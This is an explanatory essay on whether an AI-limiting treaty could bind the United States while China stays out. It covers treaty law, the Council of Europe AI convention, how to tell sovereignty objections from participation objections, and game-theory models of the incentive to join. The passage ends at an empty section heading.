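# The participation problem in AI governance: can a treaty bind the United States if China stays out?

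## What a treaty binds, and where the United States and China stand in AI

The participation problem in AI governance is that a treaty limiting artificial intelligence works only if certain states join it, but one or more of those states may do better outside it. The states that matter most are the United States and China, where most frontier AI (the most capable general models at a given time) is developed. If the United States accepted a binding limit and China did not, the result would be a unilateral constraint, a limit that in practice binds only one of two rivals. How much that would matter depends largely on what the treaty limits and how far apart the two countries are in AI when it begins to constrain development.

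### How a state becomes bound

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) contains most of the rules for making treaties. Under these rules, a state is bound only if it consents, and the negotiators choose the form of consent. Signature alone can be enough if the treaty provides for that, but more often a state signs first and ratifies later. Ratification is the formal act by which a state establishes its consent internationally, usually after domestic approval. Under Article 18, a state that has signed but not yet ratified must only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and that duty ends once the state makes clear that it does not intend to become a party.

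A treaty enters into force as its own text specifies, often once a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it. If the text is silent, every negotiating state must consent first. The Vienna Convention defines a "party" as a state that has consented to be bound by a treaty and for which the treaty is in force. All other states are non-parties, or "third states". A drafter worried about China should look at the entry-into-force clause early, because it determines whether American obligations can begin before China has consented.

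In the United States, the president needs the Senate's consent to ratify a treaty. Senators vote on a resolution of ratification, which must win two thirds of those present, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026). If all 100 senators are present, a treaty needs 67 votes, so 34 opponents can block it. The president can still decline to ratify after a successful vote, and senators may attach conditions to their consent, according to an interview on treaty practice published by the U.S. Senate. In principle, they could make Chinese ratification one of those conditions. The National Archives' *Locating Information on Historical Treaties in U.S. Senate Records* distinguishes treaties from executive agreements, which the executive branch can conclude with other nations without a Senate vote.

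None of this applies to a state that stays out. Under Article 34, a treaty gives such a state neither duties nor rights unless it agrees (United Nations, 1980). The parties can write a duty for an outsider into the treaty, but under Article 35 the duty arises only if the outsider expressly accepts it in writing.

The rule is older than the Vienna Convention and applies even to states outside it, including the United States, which signed the convention but never ratified it. LegaCarta's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a guide from the International Trade Centre, describes the whole convention as a codification of binding customary law, the law that grows out of states' settled practice. That is probably too sweeping, since the preamble refers to "codification and progressive development", but Article 34 is settled custom. A treaty between the United States and a hundred other countries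 would therefore leave China's legal obligations unchanged. The parties could still put pressure on China through trade or technology as a matter of policy, but China would not be breaking the treaty by resisting.

### Who joins, who keeps the terms, who decides

Arguments about AI treaties tend to conflate three questions: which states join (participation), whether those states keep the terms (compliance), and who decides inside a country once the treaty applies there (sovereignty).

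Treaty law distinguishes staying out of a treaty from breaking it. A state that isn't a party to a treaty has no obligations under it and so cannot break it, however much damage the state does to the treaty's purpose. Article 26 of the Vienna Convention requires parties to perform a treaty in force in good faith, and verification, the means by which they check on each other, exists to catch those who don't. Article 27 bars a party from using its internal law as an excuse for non-performance, so anyone concerned about sovereignty has to secure acceptable wording before ratification.

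In *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, McBride and Thierer (2025) raise all three questions while arguing against such treaties. They write that global AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations", which could mean that China will not sign or that it will sign and cheat. They expect countries without liberal values to stay away, and they point to China's refusal to sign even a non-binding blueprint on military AI. They also argue that nations cheat on their legal commitments when their security or prosperity is at stake. Finally, they ask what would happen if foreign governments pressed the United States to surrender some First Amendment protection in the name of "AI alignment" (making AI systems act in line with human values). This concern would remain even if China signed and fully complied.

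All of these objections may be right, but they call for different solutions. Inspectors can catch a treaty member that cheats, but they have no right to enter a country that hasn't joined. A clause leaving speech law to each country's own courts would answer the First Amendment objection but would not bring China in. McBride and Thierer close by predicting that other nations would use American limits to catch up or race ahead. This prediction applies equally to a country outside the treaty and to a member that cheats undetected, and a drafter has to know which of the two to guard against.

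The questions do affect one another. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, treats preserving sovereignty as a design goal, because governments may change their minds about AI faster than about most things and will want a plausible way out. He argues that governments are more likely to violate a treaty that leaves them too little room. Such a treaty can presumably also keep a state from joining.

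### What an AI treaty could limit

Training compute is the easiest quantity to write into a treaty. It is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation, and a treaty can forbid training runs above a certain total. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a ceiling of $10^{24}$ FLOP. Such a ceiling slows progress but doesn't stop it. Finke points out that better data and algorithms keep improving what developers can get from the same amount of computing, so a model trained at the ceiling in a few years would be more capable than one trained at it now.

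A treaty could instead name the capabilities it is meant to prevent, such as the ability to design biological weapons or automate AI research. This is closer to what people fear, but harder to check. McBride and Thierer argue that states would probably need deep access to one another's models, datasets and proprietary code to monitor compliance, and that states are highly unlikely to grant it. Counting chips is also intrusive, but less so.

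The treaty could instead limit how AI is used, especially by militaries. A rule on what an army may do with an AI system leaves a state free to build the most capable system it can.

How much China's absence would matter depends on what the treaty restricts. A compute ceiling limits what the two countries compete on, so a country outside the treaty gains for as long as the ceiling lasts. A military limit exposes the country that observes it if its rival's forces do not. A ban on some form of domestic surveillance puts a government at very little disadvantage against its rival, regardless of who else signs.

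### Why two countries, and how far apart they are

Frontier development takes a great deal of money, scarce talent and thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a concentrated supply chain. Most countries cannot assemble all of this. Scher and colleagues reckon that if the United States and China both stopped, without enforcing the halt on anyone else, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. If that estimate is roughly right, a treaty could begin with these two indispensable members and add others later. McBride and Thierer doubt that the barrier will last. They grant that state-of-the-art training is prohibitively expensive for many countries today, but add that this "is changing rapidly". If they are right, the participation of more states will become indispensable.

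Finke puts American models around seven months ahead of China's, citing a 2026 estimate by Emberson. This means that a Chinese model takes about seven months to match what an American model could already do. The estimate depends on the test used to judge two models equal, and Finke does not name one. He adopts the figure as a working assumption, on the premise that existing trends continue. It is good enough for thinking about incentives but too imprecise to set a treaty's numerical terms.

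Scher and colleagues guessed in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. That is close to Finke's figure, but Finke's is the lag between the two countries while both are advancing, whereas the 2025 figure is a forecast of how long the American lead would last after a pause.

The gap between open and closed models is also different from the gap between American and Chinese models, though people often quote it instead. Developers of open models publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, for anyone to download, while developers of closed models keep them private. The two gaps look alike because many prominent Chinese models are open and the leading American ones are mostly closed. But American companies publish open models too. Scher and colleagues list two open models with similar training compute, OpenAI's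 gpt-oss-120B at about $5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 at about $4 \times 10^{24}$. A figure for how far open models trail closed ones therefore mixes the two countries' work.

Seven months is also short compared with the time treaties take. The European Union took twenty months after signing to ratify the only binding AI treaty that countries can now join.

### A binding AI treaty without China

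That treaty is the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. It is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union. In October 2026 the Dutch government's treaty register listed signatures from 20 states and the European Union (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United States signed on the first day, and the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan had also signed. By then only the European Union had ratified the treaty, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026).

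The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from the Council's member states. The European Union's ratification counts toward the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. After four more ratifications, there is a waiting period of a little over three months. The world's first binding AI treaty therefore has no parties yet, as the Vienna Convention defines the term, and the United States has at most the limited duty of a signatory.

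Part of the delay is procedural, since ratification can require parliamentary votes, legal review and new domestic rules. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article on a Hungarian business news site, also points to self-interest, drawing on the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh. In this account, governments gain the reputational benefit when they sign, while entry into force would create a conference of the parties to interpret the text and oversee its implementation.

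China has not signed the convention and was not eligible to. Only the Council's members, the European Union and the outside states that helped draft the text may sign, and Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first-ever international legally binding AI safety* does not list China among the drafters. Once the convention is in force, the Council may invite other states to accede, but only if all existing parties consent. If the United States had ratified by then, it could veto China's invitation.

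The United States was invited to join the convention and China was shut out, but this is not the participation problem in its purest form because of what the convention leaves unregulated. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, provided that those activities respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. It also does not cover research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Each party judges for itself whether any use of AI calls for a moratorium or a ban, and the text sets no cap on training compute or capability.

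If the United States ratified the convention and China never joined, an American company could still train a model of any size, and the American armed forces could still adopt it. The new duties would mostly concern how public authorities use AI. They cover transparency, remedies for people whose rights a system has violated, and risk management, with testing before first use where appropriate. Private companies might bear some costs that their Chinese competitors escape. But a government can choose whether to apply the convention's principles to companies directly, as Norway has declared it will, or take "other appropriate measures", as Ukraine has chosen to do.

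Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemptions for national security and for most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. Because of the same exemptions, China's absence puts the signatories at little disadvantage. A government that found even these terms too demanding could denounce the convention at any time and would no longer be bound after about four months.

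## How to tell a sovereignty objection from a participation objection

A right of exit like this would reassure a government that fears losing control over its own AI law, but it would do little for one that fears China will overtake it while the treaty lasts. Politicians and commentators often voice both fears at once, and the remedies sometimes conflict. Two tests help to tell the two fears apart.

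### Two tests

An objection concerns sovereignty if it would remain after China joined on identical terms and kept them (the joining test). The objector dislikes what the treaty would let others decide, inspect or forbid inside the United States, whoever else has joined. An objection concerns participation if it would remain when the objector thought the text was perfect but China stayed out (the absence test).

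A senator who opposes foreign inspectors in American data centres has a sovereignty objection. She would still oppose them if Chinese data centres had inspectors too, but her objection would be met if the treaty provided for no inspectors. A colleague who says that a cap on training would hand the lead to China has a participation objection. He would have no complaint if China accepted and obeyed the same cap, but no redrafting would satisfy him while China stayed out.

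Without the words "and kept them", the joining test would make the fear that China would sign and cheat look like a sovereignty objection, though that fear has nothing to do with who governs the United States. Fear of cheating and fear of China's absence give the same results on both tests. An objector's reason becomes clearer when we ask whether China's signature would help if nobody could check on its compliance. Someone who says no is asking for verification.

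An objection that survives both tests usually combines two complaints in one phrase, and the drafter has to split it until each part survives only one test.

Some objections remain under the joining test and cannot be resolved by rewording the treaty. A person who thinks faster AI progress will do more good than harm will oppose a ceiling on training compute even if every country observes it. This is a sovereignty objection because it concerns what the treaty forbids at home, but a drafter can answer it only by forbidding less.

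### The Byrd-Hagel resolution

The US Senate faced a very similar problem in 1997. Negotiators were due to meet in Kyoto that December to agree on binding cuts in greenhouse gas emissions for industrialised countries, and their mandate ruled out new commitments for developing countries, including China. On 25 July the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican. Its main condition was that the United States should not sign unless the agreement also contained "new specific scheduled commitments to limit or reduce greenhouse gas emissions" for developing countries "within the same compliance period".

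This was a participation objection because scheduled limits for developing countries over the same years would have met the condition, and better wording elsewhere in the treaty would not have.

The resolution's other condition, which opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, is harder to classify. The preamble attributed the feared harm to the unequal treatment of countries and the size of the required cuts, and its examples included trade disadvantages and higher energy costs. Trade disadvantages depend largely on whether competitors face the same limits, but deep cuts could raise energy costs even if every country made them. The economic objection is therefore partly about participation and partly about the size of the cuts.

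The Byrd-Hagel Resolution only stated the Senate's opinion, and the Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 despite it. But the protocol set no emission limits for developing countries, and Clinton never sent it to the Senate. In March 2001 George W. Bush told Hagel and other senators that he opposed the protocol on the resolution's two grounds: it exempted most of the world, including China and India, and it would seriously harm the American economy. The protocol entered into force in February 2005 without the United States.

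China did become a party to the protocol, which it approved in 2002, but the text set no emission limit for it. A drafter who had asked only whether China would join would have counted this as a success, but the senators had asked for comparable limits over the same period. The joining test therefore has to specify identical terms. If China ratified an AI treaty that gave it lighter duties or a later start, the American participation objection would probably be as strong as before.

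### McBride and Thierer's objections

McBride and Thierer's free-speech objection would remain even if China joined the treaty, because Chinese acceptance of a speech restriction would not help an American whose speech it restricted. They also ask who would decide what a "safe" or "fair" model is, and cite research finding that people disagree about this even within most countries. This disagreement is a serious problem for a treaty that regulates how models behave, but it matters much less for one that counts chips or training compute, because the parties can agree on a number without agreeing on what fairness means.

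Their claim that safety agreements will never bind illiberal nations is mostly a participation objection. They cite the columnist Tyler Cowen's remark that China, Russia and many other rivals have no plans to stop developing advanced AI, which leaves the United States "no real choice other than to try to stay ahead of them". As stated, the argument would no longer apply if those rivals stopped and the United States could confirm it.

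McBride and Thierer also argue that international agreements give authoritarian governments a chance to work together to weaken international norms, as they believe Russia and China have done with rules for the internet. On this view, China's membership would make the problem worse. This objection is about who shapes the rules, so a drafter would have to look at voting rights and powers of interpretation.

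They also write that it would be foolish for the United States to "tie its own hands" with formally binding constraints, although they consider dialogue wise. The phrase covers two objections. One is that the United States would lose the freedom to change its policy, which would be true even if China were equally bound. The other is that it would be at a disadvantage against an unbound rival, a problem that would disappear if China accepted the same limit. The article ends by predicting that other nations would use American limits to catch up, which suggests that the pair worry more about the disadvantage.

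The same phrase may also express a third complaint, that a treaty would end the American lead. McBride and Thierer treat technological dominance as a key part of American national security. A ceiling that applied equally to both countries would let China catch up and then hold both at the same level, so the United States would lose its lead even if China complied perfectly. Neither a Chinese signature nor a right to withdraw would make up for that loss, so the United States would have to value the ceiling more than its lead to accept it.

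The two objections are easier to tell apart when they concern access for monitoring. American companies may refuse to show foreign inspectors their models and code, regardless of who else has agreed to do so. The American government may doubt that its own inspectors would see everything in China. Inspections would have to be less intrusive to satisfy the companies and more intrusive to satisfy the government.

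### The R Street Institute's advice

Thierer is also a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, so its case against an AI treaty is not entirely independent of his. The institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, published in May 2026 shortly before a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, advises "Talk, But Don't Sign Anything". It warns that productive talks may drift into binding limits that hold back only the side that honours them.

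The R Street Institute article cites a naval treaty that Japan openly left and a biological weapons treaty that the Soviet Union secretly broke. Both countries had joined the treaties, so the article's concern is what China would do after signing, and a Chinese signature alone would not resolve it. The article does not object to foreigners deciding American law. If China joined, stayed and complied, almost none of the objection would remain.

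The argument therefore depends on verification. According to the R Street Institute, nobody could tell a compliant AI programme from one in violation, and AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". In support, the institute notes that counting a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, is a poor measure of what the model can do. This is a reasonable objection to counting parameters, but Scher and colleagues propose limiting training compute, which might serve as an equivalent of tonnage. Reliable measurement of compute would remove much of the worry about secret cheating, but it would not stop a country from leaving openly, as Japan did.

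The institute recommends continuous dialogue, voluntary norms and channels for managing a crisis. A hotline gives foreigners no authority inside the United States and doesn't slow American developers if China ignores it, but it also places no limit on anyone's AI.

### Trump's two statements of November 2026

President Trump made his two best-known statements on the subject within eleven days of each other. On 8 November CBS broadcast the columnist Ross Douthat's interview with him (CBS News, *Read the full transcript of Ross Douthat's interview with President Trump*, 2026). Asked whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", but added that he did not want regulations to put the country in "a deep second position" behind China (The Indian Express, *US President Donald Trump says AI risks can be managed*). Financial Express'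 *'China has no guardrails'* quotes him as saying that without the technology the United States would be at "an unbelievable disadvantage".

On its face, this is a participation objection. He would reject even perfectly drafted guardrails if they let China pull ahead, and he cites China's lack of guardrails as a reason for caution.

The claim that China has no guardrails is disputable. According to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*, Douthat replied that Beijing had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, and Trump answered that whatever Xi says there is law. Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist* reports that Trump had told Fox News in September that "President Xi is the guardrail". But even strict controls inside China would give the United States little assurance, because Xi could lift them whenever he liked. To answer the objection,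 China would have to accept an international obligation that others could check.

Trump made the other statement on 19 November in Shenzhen, at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," he said, using his abbreviation for superintelligence, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called the technology "almost completely good" but said some "bad elements" needed careful management.

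The objection to "globalist regulation" is about who makes the rules, and some evidence suggests it would remain even if China joined. A year earlier, Xi had used the same forum to promote a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization that could set governance rules, while the United States rejected efforts to regulate AI in international bodies, according to Reuters' *China's Xi Uses APEC to Challenge US on AI, Trade* (2025). China was willing to join a global body and even host it in Shanghai, but this did not win over Washington. The evidence is weak because Xi was not offering a treaty with equal binding limits, and Chinese sponsorship may itself have put the Americans off.

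Read literally, Trump's objection to "anything to control or stifle SI" covers a law passed by Congress as well as a treaty, however many countries join the treaty. That is hard to reconcile with "I don't mind guardrails" unless he thinks some guardrails neither control nor stifle SI.

The two statements are easier to reconcile if Trump would accept rules agreed directly with China but not rules made by an international body. At a press conference on 20 November, he said the two countries could work together on safeguards, according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in reporting goodwill, though it attributes Trump's remarks on AI to CBS News. VOA also reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was an understanding with Xi about human involvement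 in military decisions, but no written statement from the talks included it.

That reading still leaves a problem for proposals to cap training equally. At the same press conference, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins." A president who believes this may refuse to give up an American lead, even in exchange for verified Chinese restraint. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor quoted in Global Times, thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. If he is right, Washington is more likely to accept shared rules against particular dangers than a limit on capability.

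### Answering the wrong objection

People often make the mistake of offering a withdrawal clause to someone worried about China. The clause lets the United States leave, but the United States can't recover the time it lost before leaving. Suppose the American lead is seven months, Finke's working figure, and a treaty halts American progress while China continues at its usual pace. A notice period of about four months, as in the Framework Convention, would use up more than half of the lead before American developers could resume. If China joins, the clause also lets China leave, which is one of the two dangers the R Street Institute describes.

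The opposite error is to offer China's signature to someone who rejects any international authority. Such a person objects to a foreign body having power over American developers. China's signature will not win this person over, because the body would keep that power and China would gain a say in running it.

Each remedy can also make the other problem worse. Checking on China requires inspectors, and China will probably demand to send its own to American data centres in return. Making withdrawal difficult would help keep China in the treaty, but it would hold the United States in as well. Drafters who add a concession for every objection may write clauses that cancel each other out. They need to find out which objection would decide a senator's vote.

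### When China is a pretext

Both tests assume that objectors state their real reasons. Someone who opposes every limit on AI has good reason to cite China, because the fear of falling behind a rival persuades people who don't care about keeping AI companies free from regulation. If China agreed to join the treaty, this objector would find another reason to refuse.

A conditional offer would help to show whether an objection about China is a pretext. The treaty could provide that American limits begin only after China has ratified the same limits and inspectors have confirmed that it is complying. If China stayed out, the treaty would not limit American developers, so a senator worried only about China's absence would have little reason to vote against it. A senator might still refuse for fear that China would leave later, and the drafter could ask what safeguard against that would be enough.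 If the senator would accept no safeguard, China's participation was probably never the main objection.

Other behaviour can also suggest which objection a person holds. Someone who sincerely fears a Chinese lead should be able to name the Chinese commitments that would be sufficient. They should also be willing to accept some commercial losses to slow China down, and should not object to domestic safeguards that barely slow development, such as protecting models from theft.

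On this evidence, the Trump administration's record is mixed. *With AI, what's more important for the U.S. — winning or safety?* (Kelly and Feng, 2026), an American public radio broadcast, discusses the administration's approval of advanced chip sales to China. Emily Feng, the network's White House correspondent, sees "a big tension" in wanting to beat China while selling it the hardware it needs to compete. She also says Trump and his advisers fear that China would promise restraint, "flake out" and use the time to get ahead. This fear is about compliance, and selling chips to China does not ease it.

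The sales are limited, however. VOA notes that Washington still restricts China's access to high-end chips and permits some, such as Nvidia's H200, under licence. In his November press conference, Trump signalled that he would keep the restrictions and might sell only older generations of chips, but he acknowledged that China would develop its own if it could not buy American ones. Someone who feared Chinese progress but also wanted American companies to keep their customers might well choose this policy.

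His comments on the danger itself are stronger evidence of a pretext. In September he said of an AI takeover that "the whole thing is a hoax", according to Financial Express. Someone who believes that has little reason to want a treaty against it, even if China were bound too.

Trump's executive order of December 2025 sends the Justice Department to court against AI laws passed by states such as California, according to Lautier. The order is weaker evidence of hostility to all regulation than it appears, because those laws fall mainly on American developers, and a person sincerely worried about China could oppose them too. Trump's motives will remain partly a guess until he has to accept or refuse a specific mutual limit.

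Climate policy provides a longer record of what happens when China moves closer to the American demand. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, every party submits a plan, and China pledged that its carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. This partly met the Byrd-Hagel condition. When Trump announced in 2017 that the United States would withdraw, he complained that China could go on increasing its emissions, and he also said that withdrawing would reassert American sovereignty. His complaint about China may have been sincere, since China's terms were still easier, but the sovereignty complaint would have applied whatever China pledged.

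An argument used as a pretext may still be sound. China might gain from American restraint whatever the motives of the person who says so, and other people may sincerely hold the same view. A drafter counting votes in the Senate needs to know how many opponents would change their minds if China were bound, since a treaty can pass even if 33 senators are using China as an excuse.

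## Working out whether each power gains by joining

China and the United States will each join a treaty only if their leaders expect to do better inside it than outside. A state's outside option is what it can expect if it doesn't join. Each country's outside option depends on what the other does, so the problem belongs to game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Nobody has measured most of the quantities involved, but simple models can show which ones matter, and some of these affect the decision in an unexpected direction.

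### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People who think an AI race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to hold back or race. Each does better by racing no matter what the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had held back.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) derives this result by assuming that countries want security, defined as a country's own AI capability minus its rival's, weighted by how hostile the two are. A country that slows down alone then automatically loses security, so each side cuts its safety work to the minimum. But the formula has no term for a catastrophe that ruins both countries. The paper's reason is that domination by a rival is an immediate danger, while losing control of AI is a prospective one. That reason fails if the two dangers are about equally close.

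In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Each would most like to hunt the stag with the other, but a hunter who expects his partner to chase hares should chase hares too. Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field) has this structure, which they call a trust dilemma. They think the race is so dangerous that a state would rather both sides held back than race alone. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives example payoffs. Each country gets 5 if neither races. If only one races, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. If both race, each gets something between 0 and 3.

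The disagreement is about whether a country would rather race alone or share restraint. If it would rather share restraint (a stag hunt), a treaty mostly has to convince it that the other side will comply. If it would rather race alone (a prisoner's dilemma), the treaty has to change the payoffs through penalties or benefits. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell et al., 2019) points out that any change that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt. A drafter who is unsure which one applies can therefore safely prepare for the prisoner's dilemma. The two countries may also differ, with the United States preferring shared restraint and China preferring to race alone.

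### Treaties that enforce themselves

States join treaties only by consent and can usually withdraw. The economist Scott Barrett therefore concluded that an environmental treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that no party gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds that the treaty must be profitable for its members.

A self-enforcing treaty can still be a poor one, because self-enforcement means only that the membership will not change by itself. If China does best by staying out, its absence satisfies the condition about outsiders.

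In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) used two models and found that such treaties can achieve little more than countries would without cooperating when many countries share the resource. As a toy example of how this can happen, suppose that cutting pollution costs a country 1 and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.4. Two countries will not cut together, since each would get 0.8 for a cost of 1. Three countries will, since each gains 0.2. If one of the three leaves, the other two stop cutting, so the country that left loses its gain of 0.2. But a country that leaves a group of four still gets 1.2 from the remaining three, which is more than the 0.6 it gained as a member. The treaty therefore settles at three members whether there are ten countries or a hundred, although a hundred countries cutting together would gain 39 each.

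If each cut is worth only 0.015 to every country, it takes 67 members to make cutting worthwhile. The treaty is large, but each member gains just 0.005. The literature on such treaties often finds this pessimistic pattern, in which many countries join mainly when there is little to gain. The pattern is a useful warning, but it does not always hold. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, showed that it depends on the specific formulas economists had used, and identified conditions under which large coalitions hold together even when the gains are large.

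An AI treaty has an advantage over a climate treaty because so few countries matter. If the treaty collapses without China, China can't leave and go on benefiting from everyone else's restraint, just as none of the three countries in the toy example could. The disadvantage is that a country outside an AI treaty may overtake the members as well as save money, while a country outside a climate treaty mostly just saves money. A useful model therefore has to include the gain from winning.

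### Aarne and Petrie's model

Aarne and Petrie (2025) developed such a model in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, their study of compliance checks built into AI chips. In the model, two powers already have an agreement, and each decides whether to keep it or secretly violate it. Once one side detects a violation, both race.

The model has four quantities. $U(C)$ is the value of continued cooperation, which Aarne and Petrie set at 1. $U(W)$ is the value of winning the race without a catastrophe. $P(\text{doom})$ is the chance that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides, and $P(W \mid D)$ is the chance that the side that defects first goes on to win. Losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. Neither side gains by cheating as long as

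$$U(W) \times (1 - P(\text{doom})) \times P(W \mid D) < 1.$$

In their example, Aarne and Petrie assume a prize of 1.5 and a 10% risk of catastrophe. The agreement then holds unless a side that cheats has more than a 74% chance of winning. They think quick detection would keep that chance close to 50%, because the other side could respond before the cheat had built much of a lead.

If the risk is high enough, even a side certain to win gains nothing by cheating. Aarne and Petrie give this threshold as $1/U(W)$, but their inequality implies $1 - 1/U(W)$. When the prize $U(W)$ is 1.5, the correct threshold is 33%, not 67%, so their model supports agreements at lower levels of risk than the printed formula suggests.

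In "Entering the treaty", the short passage of the analysis most relevant to participation, Aarne and Petrie treat joining as the same choice with unequal starting points, because one country may already be ahead. They conclude that, given plausible values, joining may be worthwhile even for a leader with an 80% chance of winning. That is true, but not at the values in their own example, where racing is worth $1.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.8 = 1.08$ to the leader, slightly more than the 1 it gets from the treaty. The leader would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe above about 17%.

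They add that a country that is behind could offer concessions to make cooperation more valuable to the leader. In their example, the leader needs only a little over 0.08 more, while the laggard gets 0.27 from racing and 1 from an equal treaty. The laggard could therefore give up far more than the leader needs and still be better off than if it raced. It might, for example, accept inspections earlier than the leader does or let the leader keep a somewhat higher limit on training.

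Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that their treatment of defeat is unrealistic, since most states would probably rather be dominated by a rival than destroyed by AI. Their model also does not cover a constraint that binds only the United States.

### An illustrative example

A small extension of the model can cover that case. The numbers are assumptions chosen to show how the choices relate to each other, not estimates.

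Each country gets a payoff of 1 if both are restrained, 1.5 if it wins a race, 0.2 if it loses one, and 0 in a shared catastrophe. In an open race, the United States has a 0.8 chance of winning if no catastrophe comes first. If a treaty binds only the United States, that chance falls to 0.3. Let $p$ be the risk of catastrophe in an open race, and $q$ the risk when only the United States is bound.

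An open race is worth $(0.8 \times 1.5 + 0.2 \times 0.2)(1-p)$ to the United States, or $1.24(1-p)$. The other values are calculated the same way, and the right-hand column shows the results if winning is worth 2.

| | Winning worth 1.5 | Winning worth 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Either country, both restrained | 1 | 1 |
| United States, open race | 1.24(1 − p) | 1.64(1 − p) |
| United States, bound alone | 0.59(1 − q) | 0.74(1 − q) |
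| China, open race | 0.46(1 − p) | 0.56(1 − p) |
| China, unbound while the United States is bound | 1.11(1 − q) | 1.46(1 − q) |

If winning is worth 1.5, the United States prefers a joint treaty to a race once $p$ is above about 19%. Being bound alone is worth at most 0.59, a value it reaches only if American restraint removes all of the danger. Racing is worth more than that as long as $p$ is below about 52%. Between 19% and 52%, the United States therefore ranks a joint treaty first, a race second, and a treaty without China last.

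The United States can sincerely object to China's absence only between 19% and 52%. Below 19%, the United States would race even if China signed, so China's absence is only a pretext. Above 52%, the danger may be great enough that the United States should restrain itself even if China stays out.

The United States is reluctant to join because it is ahead. If it had only an even chance of winning, an open race would be worth just $0.85(1-p)$, and a joint treaty would be better at any level of risk. Finke also expects the incentives to join to be sensitive to the gap between the two countries.

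### China's choice, and what conditional limits change

Whether China gains by joining depends on whether the treaty would still bind the United States if China refused. If it would, staying out is worth $1.11(1-q)$ to China, compared with 1 for joining, so China free rides if $q$ is below about 10%.

China therefore has the strongest incentive to stay out when American restraint does the most to reduce the risk. If an open race carries a 30% risk of catastrophe and American limits alone cut it to 5%, China gets about 1.05 by staying out and has no reason to sign. If they cut it only to 20%, China gets about 0.89 outside and does better to join, because its own programme has become one of the main threats to it.

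Now suppose that American limits begin only when China joins. If China stays out, it no longer benefits from American restraint. It faces an open race in which it is behind, worth $0.46(1-p)$, and joining is better at any level of risk. Changing when the limits begin therefore changes China's decision, even if the limits themselves stay the same.

This works only if China believes that the United States would race if China refused. In the example, that threat is credible up to a risk of about 52%. Above that level, Chinese negotiators might guess that the Americans were frightened enough to restrain themselves anyway, and wait. An American government that is very worried about AI may therefore be in a weaker bargaining position than one that is moderately worried.

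Concessions could widen the range in which both sides agree. Even in an open race with no risk, the two countries' values add up to 1.70, compared with 2 under a joint treaty, so some bargain would suit both if China could transfer value to the United States without loss. That is a big assumption, since neither country can hand over a share of its security the way a company hands over cash.

### How much the prize matters

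If winning is worth 2, the United States prefers a joint treaty to racing only when the risk is above 39%, and prefers racing to being bound alone until the risk reaches about 55%. The range in which it wants a treaty only if China joins therefore shrinks from 33 percentage points to 16. China also has more reason to free ride, and now does so whenever $q$ is below 31.5%. Conditional limits still lead China to join, because an open race is worth only $0.56(1-p)$ to it.

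Aarne and Petrie set the value of the prize at 1.5 as a compromise. A state that cares mostly about keeping what it has would value it near 1, while a state that values every extra unit of territory and resources equally would value it between 2 and 10. At 10, the United States would refuse a joint treaty until it put the risk of catastrophe at about 88%. A president who believes that whoever wins superintelligence wins everything is valuing the prize toward the high end of that range.

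Fear of losing has a different effect from hope of winning, though politicians tend to treat them as the same argument. Vice President JD Vance has warned that an American pause for safety could leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. If losing is worth 0 instead of 0.2, and the prize is back at 1.5, the United States wants a joint treaty once the risk passes about 17%, but rejects restraint alone up to about 63%. Greater fear of China makes restraint alone less attractive, as Vance would expect, but it makes a joint treaty more attractive, because an open race still carries a one-in-five chance of losing.

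### What the example omits

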